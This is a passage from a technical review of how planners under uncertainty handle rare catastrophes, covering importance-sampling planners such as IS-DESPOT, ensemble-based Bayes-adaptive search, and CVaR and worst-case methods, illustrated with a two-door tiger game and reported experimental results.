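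The second test was closer to a rare catastrophe. In a simulation of a rover called Hyperion, one wheel jammed against a rock and later came free, and then the gear on another wheel broke. The two faults had different causes but produced similar sensor readings. The ordinary filter essentially failed to identify them and still made errors with 100,000 particles. The risk-sensitive filter's error was practically zero with 1,000 or more particles.

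That is at least a hundredfold saving, but it depended on Thrun and colleagues tuning the loss function by hand and listing the possible faults beforehand. Their method allocates particles among known dangers, and gives none to a danger that has zero probability in the model.

Dearden, Willeke and colleagues describe two other approaches from the same rover project. One groups similar states and examines them individually only if the evidence points to their group, so a few particles can cover many faults. The other samples only the type of fault and represents continuous quantities, such as wheel speed, with formulas, which leaves more particles to cover the different faults.

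### Later resampling methods

In *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) address particle loss inside the search tree. They note that POMCP, DESPOT and two later planners depend on the basic particle filter. This filter works badly when an observation is very informative, because most of the particles then represent states that the observation makes unlikely.

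A common warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of particles. Suppose that five of 500 particles put the tiger on the right and the agent hears three alarming sounds without resampling. Those five particles now hold about 65% of the weight, which is correct, but the ESS has fallen to about 12. In a larger problem, where the dangerous models also differ in other ways, most of the agent's belief about the danger would rest on five examples.

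Resampling makes the weights equal again by copying the successful particles, which adds no variety. Zhang and colleagues' planner therefore also changes the particles, moving them from the old distribution to the new one through a series of intermediate distributions. At each stage it reweights the particles, resamples them, and then makes random changes that preserve the intermediate distribution. They report much better performance than existing planners on several difficult problems.

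With the gradual approach, particles can move toward a hypothesis that a new warning has made likely. If the random changes can reach the dangerous hypothesis, the agent may recover it after a warning even if no particle represented it before. But the method is designed to approximate the correct probabilities without accounting for losses, so before any warning, a small set of particles will still usually leave out an unlikely danger.

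### A belief over a dozen learned models

Some agents have to learn their models entirely from a fixed set of recorded data. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a Bayes-adaptive problem in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They train an ensemble of $K$ neural networks on the same data to predict the next state and the reward. Each network starts with different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order. In one set of experiments, $K$ ranged from 6 to 13.

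The belief is a list of $K$ probabilities, one for each model, all equal to $1/K$ at first. After each transition, the planner updates them by Bayes' rule, using the probability that each model assigned to the next state and reward. Earlier methods of this kind generally treated the models as equally reliable throughout. Updating the probabilities made the predictions more accurate in 10 of 12 tasks.

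All the models may be wrong about situations that the data doesn't cover, so Chen and colleagues add some pessimism. Each model predicts the reward and the value of what comes next, and the planner subtracts a penalty in proportion to how much these predictions differ:

$$\tilde r = r-\lambda\cdot \mathrm{std}\big[\,r_i+\gamma Q_i\,\big]_{i=1}^{K}$$

Here $r$ is the reward before the penalty, $r_i$ is the reward that model $i$ predicts, $Q_i$ is the estimated value of the next state it predicts, and the user chooses $\lambda$.

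The planner then searches a tree, updating its belief explicitly at every simulated step because it can't use root sampling. With continuous states, almost every simulation would reach a new state, so the search keeps a limited list of next states for each action and reuses them. Reusing states changes how often each model reaches each branch, so the filtering that root sampling relies on no longer gives the right probabilities. A policy network learns from the search results, and the trained agent acts without searching.

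On 12 simulated walking and running tasks, the method had an average score of 80.25, where 100 is expert performance, compared with 76.50 for the next-best model-based method. It also did well on three tasks in controlling a simulated fusion reactor. A separate series of experiments, with a different form of penalty, shows what each part contributed:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline with equally weighted models | 65.2 |
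| Belief updates added | 71.06 |
| Belief updates and tree search | 74.45 |
| Belief updates and tree search, no penalty | 60.55 |

Without the penalty, the full method did worse than the baseline. This is strong evidence that exploiting model errors is a serious problem and that Bayesian updating over a dozen models doesn't solve it. But each task's score comes from about 300 test episodes, too few to reliably reveal a 1-in-1,000 accident.

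The list of next states is also very short. In nine of the 12 tasks, the published settings let the search keep only one next state per action, so an outcome with a probability of 1% would be missing from a given action's list 99% of the time. The policy network learns from many searches, which may partly compensate.

The ensemble can represent an unlikely danger only crudely. If the models were independent draws from the correct belief, an ensemble of 13 would miss a 1% hypothesis 88% of the time, and an ensemble of six would miss it 94% of the time. If one of the 13 did contain the danger, its starting weight would be 1 in 13, nearly eight times too high. Real ensembles could be worse than independent draws, because all the networks learn from the same data. If that data contains no disaster, none of the networks has trained on one, even if each received the data in a different order.

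If one model does predict a disaster, the penalty can make the agent far more careful than the belief alone would. Suppose one of ten models predicts a loss of 10,000 and the other nine predict a gain of 10. With equal weights, the predicted loss lowers the average by 1,001, and with $\lambda=1$ the penalty subtracts another 3,003. The penalty weights all the models equally, whatever the current belief, so it would still be 3,003 if evidence reduced the dangerous model's probability to one in a million. It would also be 3,003 if the unusual model predicted a gain of 10,020 instead of a disaster.

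If every model leaves the danger out, the models may agree closely, and the penalty for the dangerous action is then close to zero. Bayes' rule can't help, because it only moves weight between the models already in the ensemble. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the planner's estimate after $N$ simulations is at most

$$C N^{-\kappa}+\gamma^{D}\varepsilon$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants, $D$ is the search depth and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the values at the ends of the branches. But this is the error relative to the best value in the pessimistic problem built from the ensemble. If no model contains the tiger on the right, more simulations bring the planner closer to the best plan for a house in which the right door is always safe.

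## Can a planner sample the dangerous hypotheses on purpose?

A planner can use importance sampling to draw a dangerous hypothesis more often than its probability suggests, as long as the belief still contains that hypothesis. It gives those draws less weight to compensate, so it can include an unlikely catastrophe in almost every sample without exaggerating the risk. In experiments on tasks with a rare, severe loss, this greatly improved the agent's decisions. But the designer first has to know where the danger lies, or a program has to learn it.

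### More draws, smaller weights

Suppose a planner wants the average return of a plan over all hypotheses, weighted by the belief $b$. Instead of drawing from $b$, it draws $N$ hypotheses from another distribution $q$ and calculates

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(m_i)\,f(m_i), \qquad w(m)=\frac{b(m)}{q(m)}$$

where $f(m)$ is the plan's return if hypothesis $m$ is true. A hypothesis that $q$ produces ten times too often counts a tenth as much per draw. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every hypothesis that contributes to the true average.

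In the two-door game, suppose the planner puts the tiger on the right in 60% of its draws instead of 1%. Each of those draws has a weight of 0.01/0.6, or 1/60, and each draw with the tiger on the left has a weight of 0.99/0.4, or 2.475. The expected estimate for opening the right door is

$$0.4\times 2.475\times 10 \;-\; 0.6\times \tfrac{1}{60}\times 10{,}000 = 9.9-100=-90.1$$

This is the exact value, and single estimates are now much closer to it. With 32 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 17, compared with 176 for ordinary sampling, which would need about 3,600 draws to do as well. The chance that all 32 draws miss the dangerous hypothesis falls from 72% to about 2 in 10 trillion.

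The method also works with root sampling. If 10,000 simulations start this way and the agent listens in all of them, about 900 with the tiger on the right and 3,400 with the tiger on the left produce a reassuring sound. Multiplying these counts by their weights gives 15 and 8,415, the same numbers that ordinary root sampling produces on average. The tree still filters the models by Bayes' rule, but it has about 900 dangerous simulations to work with instead of 15.

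Without the weights, the planner would treat the 60% share as the actual probability and wait for reassuring sounds to lead by six instead of three, roughly doubling the time it spends listening.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This normalised estimate is slightly biased for small samples but often varies less. In the example above, it varies more, with a standard deviation of about 36.

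### Which states deserve extra draws

IS-DESPOT adds importance sampling to DESPOT, a planner that searches a tree built from a fixed set of scenarios. Luo and colleagues, who introduced it in 2016, knew of no earlier use of importance sampling in robot planning under uncertainty, although the risk-sensitive particle filter had applied a similar idea to belief tracking.

In the longer version of the paper, Luo and colleagues prove which distribution gives the most accurate estimate of a plan's value. If $v$ is the plan's return from a starting state $s$, the best distribution is

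$$q(s)\;\propto\; b(s)\,\sqrt{E[v\mid s]^2+\mathrm{Var}(v\mid s)}$$

The mean matters because a state with a large average gain or loss contributes a lot to the total. The variance matters because the planner estimates the return from each state by simulation, and when a plan usually succeeds but occasionally fails badly, the planner needs many simulations to estimate the average accurately.

In the two-door game, nearly all of the extra weight comes from the variance. Luo and colleagues ran ordinary DESPOT many times and found that its returns had a mean of 4.36 and a variance of 7.34 with the tiger on the left. With the tiger on the right, the mean was −65.84 and the variance about 567,000, because the agent usually listened and escaped but sometimes lost 10,000. The square root of the variance plus the squared mean is about 5.1 for the left and 756 for the right. Weighting these values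 by the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gives the tiger on the right 60% of the draws, compared with 13% if only the means were used.

This result doesn't depend on DESPOT's mistakes. In the single-round game, even under the best policy, the agent sometimes hears three misleading sounds, and sampling based on that policy's returns would place the tiger on the right in about 55% of the draws.

As evidence arrives, the planner can multiply its updated belief by the same two factors. The table shows what would happen with 32 draws before each decision.

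| Net reassuring sounds | Chance of the tiger on the right | Share of importance-sampled draws | Missed by 32 ordinary draws | Missed by 32 importance-sampled draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 60% | 72% | practically never |
| 1 | 1 in 562 | 21% | 94% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 1 in 3,180 | 4.4% | 99% | 23% |
| 3 | 1 in 18,015 | 0.8% | 99.8% | 77% |

After one reassuring sound, opening the door is still not worth the risk, and the planner almost never misses the danger. After two, missing it does little harm. After three, the planner often misses it, but the best policy would open the door anyway.

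As in DESPOT, fewer dangerous scenarios still remain deeper in the tree. About 5% of sets of 32 importance-sampled draws from the start of the game contain no scenario with both the tiger on the right and a misleading first sound, compared with 47% of sets of 500 ordinary draws. Luo and colleagues changed how they sampled states but not observations, and they suggest sampling critical observations more often as a next step.

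### The most direct test of underweighting

DESPOT and IS-DESPOT build the same kind of tree and differ mainly in how they draw scenarios, so a difference in their scores is good evidence about the effect of the sampling method. Luo and colleagues compared them on five tasks, with one second of planning per step and 500 scenarios (100 in Pocman, the version of Pac-Man that Silver and Veness used). They also tested POMCP, with its exploration constant tuned for each task. The table gives average discounted returns with 95% confidence intervals.

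| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door game | −5.60 ± 1.51 | −2.20 ± 1.78 | 3.70 ± 0.49 | 3.75 ± 0.47 |
| Collision avoidance | −4.19 ± 0.07 | −1.05 ± 0.27 | −0.87 ± 0.19 | −0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Mine clearing | −17.11 ± 2.74 | −11.09 ± 2.45 | −3.45 ± 1.76 | −3.69 ± 1.80 |
| RockSample | 15.32 ± 0.28 | 18.37 ± 0.28 | 18.30 ± 0.32 | 18.68 ± 0.28 |
| Pocman | 294.16 ± 4.06 | 317.90 ± 4.17 | 315.13 ± 4.92 | 326.92 ± 3.89 |

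In the two-door game, importance sampling turned an average loss into a gain, and IS-DESPOT with 32 scenarios did better than DESPOT with 500. This is strong evidence that DESPOT did badly because its samples missed the dangerous cases. POMCP did even worse than DESPOT, but it also searches differently, so its score is weaker evidence about sampling.

In the collision task, an aircraft crosses a grid toward an obstacle that drifts up and down at random. The aircraft tracks the obstacle with a noisy sensor and receives a penalty of 1 for each change of course and 1,000 for a collision. With 500 scenarios, only the normalised version was clearly better than DESPOT. The unnormalised version's advantage appeared mainly with fewer scenarios.

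The mine-clearing robot gains 10 for each correct report and loses 10 for each mistaken one. Driving over a mine loses it 1,000 and ends the run. IS-DESPOT set off fewer mines, and the improvement persisted as the number of scenarios grew to 500. The task has about $10^{49}$ states, so the method isn't limited to toy problems. However, mines aren't very rare in this task, since each of the 100 squares contains one with probability 0.05.

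In RockSample, a robot collects valuable rocks, and the largest penalty for a mistake is 10. Importance sampling made little difference there because there was no rare disaster to find. The original tiger game is a cleaner control because the tiger's two possible positions are equally likely and carry the same penalty. The best sampling distribution is therefore the natural one, and the two planners draw identical samples.

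Pocman falls in between, because being caught by a ghost is a large loss but not an unusual one. The normalised version improved on DESPOT by about 3%. Luo and colleagues also tried a hand-designed distribution that made the ghosts chase the player more often, by the same amount at every distance. With it, the planner scored 317.02, no better than ordinary DESPOT. The learned distribution also made the ghosts chase more often, but by an amount that depended on their distance from the player.

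### Pedestrians who change their minds

Luo and colleagues also tested the planner on Scooter, a small self-driving vehicle, in a busy university plaza. They had too little driving data to learn a distribution, so they examined near-collisions from earlier runs with DESPOT. DESPOT had failed to sample pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, pedestrians who walked straight into the vehicle, and brakes that failed several steps in a row. They built a distribution by hand that made all of these more likely to be sampled.

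In one staged test, a pedestrian walked toward a shop and then turned toward a garage, across the vehicle's path. Before the turn, the belief gave the garage a low probability, and almost none of DESPOT's 100 scenarios had the pedestrian going there. Under DESPOT, the vehicle accelerated and had to make an emergency stop. Under IS-DESPOT, which sampled the garage much more often, the vehicle held its speed and slowed down in time when the pedestrian turned.

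Each planner was also tested on 15,000 simulated drives, which give stronger evidence than a single staged encounter. IS-DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times lower, with about the same travel time and smoothness. Raising the penalty for a collision did not reduce the collision rate much. That points to missing samples as the cause, because a larger penalty can't change a plan if none of the sampled futures contains a collision.

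### A similar rule for minds with few samples

Psychologists have derived nearly the same rule for people who must decide after imagining only a few outcomes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, call it utility-weighted sampling. They start from the expected squared error of an estimate, which is the square of its bias plus its variance. As the number of samples grows, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, so they choose the distribution that minimises the variance:

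$$q(o)\;\propto\; p(o)\,\big|u(o)-E[u]\big|$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ and $u(o)$ is its utility compared with not acting.

The ideal rule is circular, because it requires the expected utility $E[u]$ that the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues replace $E[u]$ with the average result of similar past decisions, or with zero if there are none.

Their first example is Russian roulette, where the thrill is worth 1 and death is worth $-10^9$. Someone who imagined outcomes at their natural frequency would need 51 samples to refuse to play at least 99.99% of the time, but one utility-weighted sample is enough. Their second example is a one-in-a-million disaster that is also worth $-10^9$. Ordinary sampling needs about 700,000 samples for an even chance of including the disaster, while a single utility-weighted sample includes it more than 99.8% of the time.

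With $E[u]$ set to zero, the decision becomes a vote. The person imagines a few outcomes, counts how many favour acting and how many favour declining, and follows the majority. For a gamble that wins $G$ or loses $L$, the chance that a sample votes against is

$$\frac{pL}{pL+(1-p)G}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when the gamble loses on average. More votes therefore make the right decision more likely.

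The two-door game shows how efficient this can be. Suppose the agent must now either open the right door or walk away with nothing.

| Net reassuring sounds | Better choice | Refusals with 500 ordinary draws | Refusals with 1 utility-weighted draw | Refusals with 15 utility-weighted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk away | 59% | 64% | 87% |
| 2 | Open the door | 15% | 24% | 1% |

Fifteen utility-weighted draws lead to better decisions than 500 ordinary ones in both situations, but the value estimates can be far off. Because the method uses the normalised formula, an estimate from a single draw equals the utility of the outcome drawn. After one reassuring sound, that estimate is either 10 or −10,000, while the true value is −7.81. An agent that used such an estimate to decide how much utility to give up for more information could give up far too much.

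The theory therefore predicts that people will overweight extreme events. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and analyzed the answers of the 78 who passed the attention checks. Across 37 events, the more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Estimates for murder were more than 100 times too high, while those for headaches were about right. The result fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because extreme events also get more news coverage, which earlier research had linked to overestimation.

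The prediction is compatible with the earlier experiments in which people underweighted rare losses after sampling gambles by clicking buttons. The buttons produced outcomes at their natural frequency, and people who never saw a rare loss could not replay it.

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that minimising the variance alone is optimal only for large samples, whereas the theory is about small ones. Their corrected rule multiplies the probability of sampling an outcome by

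$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{|u(o)-E[u]|\sqrt{s}}}$$

where $s$ is the number of samples. The factor is close to 1 for extreme outcomes and larger for ordinary ones, so ordinary outcomes get a larger share of the draws than under the original rule. With the payoffs of the two-door game, the correction hardly matters. After one reassuring sound, it lowers the dangerous share of a single draw from 64% to 63%.

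### Learning where the danger is

A planner can use these rules only if it has some estimate of how bad each hypothesis is. Luo and colleagues got their estimates from 50,000 simulated runs of ordinary DESPOT for each task. They ran these before the agent began to act. That is far more simulation than the planner can do in one second, and the planner reuses the result at every decision.

Like training on sampled tasks, this preparation can miss a rare hypothesis. If each run starts from a state drawn at its natural probability, 50,000 runs will miss a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 61% of the time, and the data will then give no reason to draw it more often. A designer can deliberately start some runs from that hypothesis only if they already know about it.

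Most tasks have too many states to record each one, so Luo and colleagues grouped them by a few hand-picked features. For mine clearing, these were the number of unreported mines and the distance to the nearest one. All the states in a group share one factor, so dangerous and harmless states in the same group keep their natural proportions. If the features don't capture what makes a hypothesis dangerous, the planner still draws it too rarely.

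In the collision task, the learned factor was zero when the aircraft was five columns from the obstacle and at least ten rows above or below it. This was harmless because the two could no longer collide. But if every recorded run from some group of states happened to have zero cost, the formula would also give that group a factor of zero, and the planner would never sample those states, even if they could lead to a collision.

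The best distribution also depends on a plan that the planner hasn't found yet. Luo and colleagues show that a distribution suited to one plan also works for similar plans, whose returns have nearly the same mean and variance in every state. Reckless and careful plans don't meet this condition. With the tiger on the right, opening the door immediately loses 10,000, while the best policy loses about 52 on average, so the squared means differ by a factor of about 37,000. In this game, the 60% share works for both plans anyway. In a larger problem, a distribution learned from one way of acting might miss hypotheses under which another is dangerous.

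*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) replaced the features with a neural network that learns which behaviours of other drivers to sample. The planner searches for the plan with the highest estimated value, and the network is trained to choose draws that make that value as low as possible. With the correct weights, changing the draws doesn't change the average estimate for a fixed plan, so the network can lower the planner's estimate mainly by removing the overestimate that comes from choosing a plan whose dangers happened not to appear in the sample.

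In 400 simulated test drives through dense traffic, *LEADER* had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps and also drove further than the other methods. A planner that sampled every possible route equally had 0.014, and a planner that favoured routes leading to an early collision had 0.016. Neither of these drew routes at their natural probability, so the experiment doesn't compare *LEADER* with ordinary sampling. *LEADER* needed about 19 hours of training to overtake the better of the two. It can emphasise only the routes that its map lists for each vehicle, so it can't account for a driver who does something else.

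### When weights multiply

Importance sampling is harder when the danger comes from a chain of chance events instead of one hidden fact. If the planner changes the probabilities at every step, a simulation's weight is the product of the weights at all its steps, so even small changes compound.

Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of entering the road at each of 20 time steps, and the planner raises this to 20% when it samples scenarios. In reality, the pedestrian stays on the pavement throughout about 82% of the time. Only 1.2% of the sampled scenarios have this outcome, and each has a weight of 71. A set of 100 scenarios would include none of them 31% of the time. The planner would then have many samples of the danger but none of the usual case, in which driving on is safe, and it might stop unnecessarily.

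The theory has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for IS-DESPOT that matches DESPOT's, except that the error term is multiplied by

$$W_{\max}=\Big(\max \frac{p}{q}\Big)^{D}$$

where $p/q$ is the weight of a single step and $D$ is the depth of the tree. If the largest weight at any step is only 1.1, then over 90 steps $W_{\max}$ is about 5,300. It can never be below 1, so the guarantee is at best as strong as DESPOT's, which was already too loose to rule out ignoring the tiger. The case for IS-DESPOT therefore rests on the experiments.

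Bayes-adaptive planning can avoid most of this problem. The true model doesn't change, so the planner can draw one model from $q$ at the root and sample every later step from that model as usual. Each simulation then has a single weight, however long it runs. *LEADER* samples the hidden intentions of other drivers in the same way. Luo and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to other planners, including POMCP, but their experiments cover only hidden states and chance events with known rules.

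Another safeguard, called defensive importance sampling, is to draw some of the sample from the natural distribution. If half the draws in the pedestrian example came from the natural distribution, no weight could exceed 2. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that the method limits the worst-case variance. It didn't improve their own estimates, possibly because their learned distributions were already close to the natural one.

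### Finding one way to fail and missing another

An adaptive sampler can miss some failures because it concentrates on the ones it has already found. Corso and colleagues estimated how often a controller lets a pendulum fall, to the left or the right, under random pushes. The true rate was about 1 in 51,000. With 50,000 simulations and a single learned distribution, their best method tended to find falls to only one side and estimated about half the true risk.

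The estimates' relative errors also varied little, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across ten repeats, so a user who checked the method by rerunning it would have seen no sign of a problem. Learning two distributions at once let each cover one side and reduced the average error from 51% to 10%, but the experimenters knew that there were two sides to look for.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied the same problem in language models. A model acting as an agent might, very rarely, write commands that delete important data. They changed the model's parameters to make a chosen failure more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted the results to estimate how likely the failure is in the original model.

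They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In the group of events where this was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even counting the training of the altered model.

The search needs a signal that points toward the failure before it occurs. The ideal signal would be the probability that the text so far will end in failure, but at the start of the text, that probability is the number being estimated. The search therefore uses a rough substitute, such as how likely the model is to issue a delete command at all. If the substitute doesn't account for some route to the failure, the altered model may rarely take that route. Stable weights in the sample don't show that every route has been covered.

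Yang and colleagues measure the risk of a fixed model before deployment. A planner would have to find the dangerous cases again whenever its belief or available actions changed, usually within seconds.

### Searching for severe cases while planning

Some recent planners look for bad cases during the search, but they also change the agent's objective. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) adapts sparse sampling to robust planning, which judges each action by the least favourable model in a set of plausible ones. On two benchmark tasks where the agent's model was wrong, the adapted planner had far fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary sparse sampling.

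Other planners concentrate on the worst outcomes instead of the worst models. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) tested two of them on a grid with a few heavily penalized squares. Ordinary tree search tended to take the diagonal route and often stepped on those squares, while the new methods went around them. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) similarly adapts three existing planners that handle hidden states. These planners can give a severe outcome more influence than its probability justifies, whereas importance sampling with correct weights aims to give it influence in exact proportion to its probability. Averaging over the worst sampled outcomes still leaves out any disaster that the planner never sampled.

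No choice of $q$ helps if the simulator can't produce the disaster. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars that learn to predict video of the road ahead. Most of the training recordings come from vehicles whose drivers resolved conflicts before they became collisions. A model trained on them learns what follows a dangerous moment only from cases that ended well, so it can simulate a near miss repeatedly without ever producing a crash. The paper adds videos of real accidents to the training data and uses the resulting model to choose the car's actions. It also tests those choices on sensor recordings of staged pedestrian crossings.

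## Does planning for the worst cases restore the right amount of caution?

Worst-case planning is designed to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Luo and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the expected return correctly. The extra weight in worst-case planning can make up for a catastrophe that the planner has underweighted, but only if the planner still gives the dangerous hypothesis some probability. If the planner's probabilities were already right, the extra weight makes the agent more cautious than its beliefs justify.

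### The average over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Greenberg and colleagues used to train agents, is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return. An equivalent definition uses an imaginary adversary who changes the probabilities:

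$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}E[\xi Z],\qquad 0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad E[\xi]=1$$

Here $Z$ is the return and $\xi$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely.

In the two-door game, opening the right door immediately has a CVaR of −991 at $\alpha=0.1$, because CVaR raises the tiger's probability from 1% to 10%. At $\alpha=0.01$ the probability rises to 100%, and the CVaR is −10,000. The next table gives the figures for plans in which the agent listens first. In these plans, as in the best policy, the agent opens the left door when alarming sounds outnumber the others by five.

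| Lead before opening the right door | Expected return | Average over the worst 10% | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | −4.9 | −61 |
| 4 | 4.2 | −2.5 | −18 |
| 5 | 2.8 | −3.6 | −13 |

Of these plans, the best at $\alpha=0.1$ waits for a lead of four, and the best at $\alpha=0.01$ waits for five. Waiting for four instead of three reduces the chance of opening the right door and finding the tiger from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 103,000, but lowers expected return by 0.9. The expected return already includes the tiger's full penalty, so an agent that makes this trade is expressing a preference about risk rather than correcting an error.

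The same reweighting can correct an error in the belief if the two happen to match in size. Suppose an approximate belief gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the tiger is behind the right door, when the correct probability is 1 in 100. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can restore the correct weight when the agent considers opening that door. But a user who knew the belief was wrong by a factor of ten could correct it directly.

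### RAMCP: an adversary with a list of models

In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) let the adversary control the belief. Their algorithm, Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), starts with a finite list of models and a probability for each. It averages the agent's return within each model, then applies CVaR to those averages. The agent therefore guards against being wrong about the model, but not against bad luck within a model.

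Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. For every model on the list, simulate the possible sequences of actions and weight the results by the adversary's current belief.
2. Estimate how well the agent's strategy does in each model.
3. Solve a linear program to find the belief that lowers the agent's average return most, within the limit that $\alpha$ sets.

The agent responds to the average of the adversary's past beliefs, and the adversary responds to the average of the agent's past strategies. Sharma and colleagues proved that one version, RAMCP-F, converges to an optimal strategy. A faster version, RAMCP-I, has no such proof but gave similar results in their experiments.

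RAMCP simulates every listed model in every round, so it can't miss even a very unlikely one by chance. But the list must be short enough to go through repeatedly, and the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

In the first experiment, the agent chose twice among four options, with two possible models that had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. One option revealed the true model safely, for a low reward. Another also revealed it and had a higher average reward, but that reward varied greatly between the models. As $\alpha$ fell, the agent's expected return fell and its return in the worse model rose.

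The second experiment simulated a patient whose health ranged from 0 (death) to 19 and started at 3. The agent chose among three treatments, and the patient had one of 15 response profiles. One profile had a probability of 0.25 and the others about 0.054 each. Sharma and colleagues ran the planner 500 times for each value of $\alpha$, then calculated how well it would do if the true probabilities differed from the ones it had used. With $\alpha=1$, it did best when the probabilities were right, but its results could worsen rapidly when they were wrong. With $\alpha=0.2$, it was much less sensitive to such errors but had a lower return when the probabilities were right. With $\alpha=0.6$, it kept much of this protection and lost only a little return. A common alternative, which transforms the rewards exponentially to penalize risk, had a lower expected return across all the probabilities tested.

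These results are good evidence that RAMCP protects against moderately wrong probabilities. They provide less evidence about rare catastrophes, because even the least likely profile had a probability of about 5%.

### Risk-averse planning over whole futures

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied CVaR to the total return, so that their agent guards against bad luck as well as a bad model. They prove that this is equivalent to a game in which an adversary can change both the belief over models and the probabilities of chance events within each model, subject to a single limit on the combined change. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can multiply the probability of any complete sequence of events by at most ten, so if it doubles the probability of one bad event, it can multiply the probability of what follows by at most five.

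The RA-BAMCP planner searches a tree in which the agent picks an action, the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states, and the next state is sampled from the changed probabilities. The adversary can make infinitely many changes, so the search considers a few at first and gradually adds more. It chooses the additions by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the changes already tried and uses that model to predict which new one would hurt the agent most.

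RA-BAMCP can't use root sampling, because the adversary's allowed moves depend on the exact probabilities of the next states. It computes the belief at every node instead, so a dangerous hypothesis can't disappear from the belief partway down the tree, but this rules out complicated priors. The adversary can also make simulations visit the consequences of that hypothesis more often.

Rigter and colleagues tested the planner on two tasks, with 2,000 runs per method. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which averages 10 in 11 under the prior. In a driving task, the agent chooses between roads whose travel times it has to learn, and the road that is fastest on average can also cause the longest delays. For each column of the table, every method except BAMCP was set to maximize that column's measure.

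| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration with the full belief | 10.00 | 20.77 | not tested | not tested |
| Value iteration with the averaged model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| BAMCP | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

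RA-BAMCP came first or close to first in every column. Value iteration with the full belief did slightly better at betting, but it took over two hours to compute and was too slow for the driving task. RA-BAMCP took 18 to 79 seconds per run. In the second column, the differences between the four risk-averse methods are within the margin of error.

The averaged model's score of zero shows how discarding uncertainty hurts a planner. If the chance of winning were exactly 10 in 11, the agent would lose six rounds in a row about once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual prior, which puts most of its weight near certain victory or certain defeat, it would do so about once in 54. Rigter and colleagues attribute the poor score to this kind of underestimate.

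BAMCP's average return in the betting game was 59.4, while no other method in the table averaged more than 46.8. In the driving task it averaged 50.2, about the same as the 49.7 for policy gradient when set for the worst 20%. BAMCP had a different objective, so its low scores in the table don't show that it underweighted anything.

### A missing model stays missing

Neither adversary can add a hypothesis to the belief. Each adversary multiplies a model's original probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero at any $\alpha$ above zero.

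Suppose a planner for the two-door game applies CVaR to a sample of 32 models. In the 72% of samples that include no model with the tiger on the right, opening that door has a CVaR of 10 at every $\alpha$, so the agent is reckless. If exactly one of the 32 models is dangerous, its share is already three times too high, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the adversary can raise it to 31%, which makes the agent far too cautious.

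The policy-gradient method in the table has this weakness because it represents its belief with 25 sampled models. A sample of that size would omit a hypothesis with 1% probability 78% of the time. RAMCP avoids random omissions, but someone still has to include the dangerous model in its list of models.

### Pessimism over the plausible models

Another approach ignores the exact probabilities of the plausible models and plans for the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models by current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number $\beta$. It then follows the policy

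$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M^\beta} V_m^\pi$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_m^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is true. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe.

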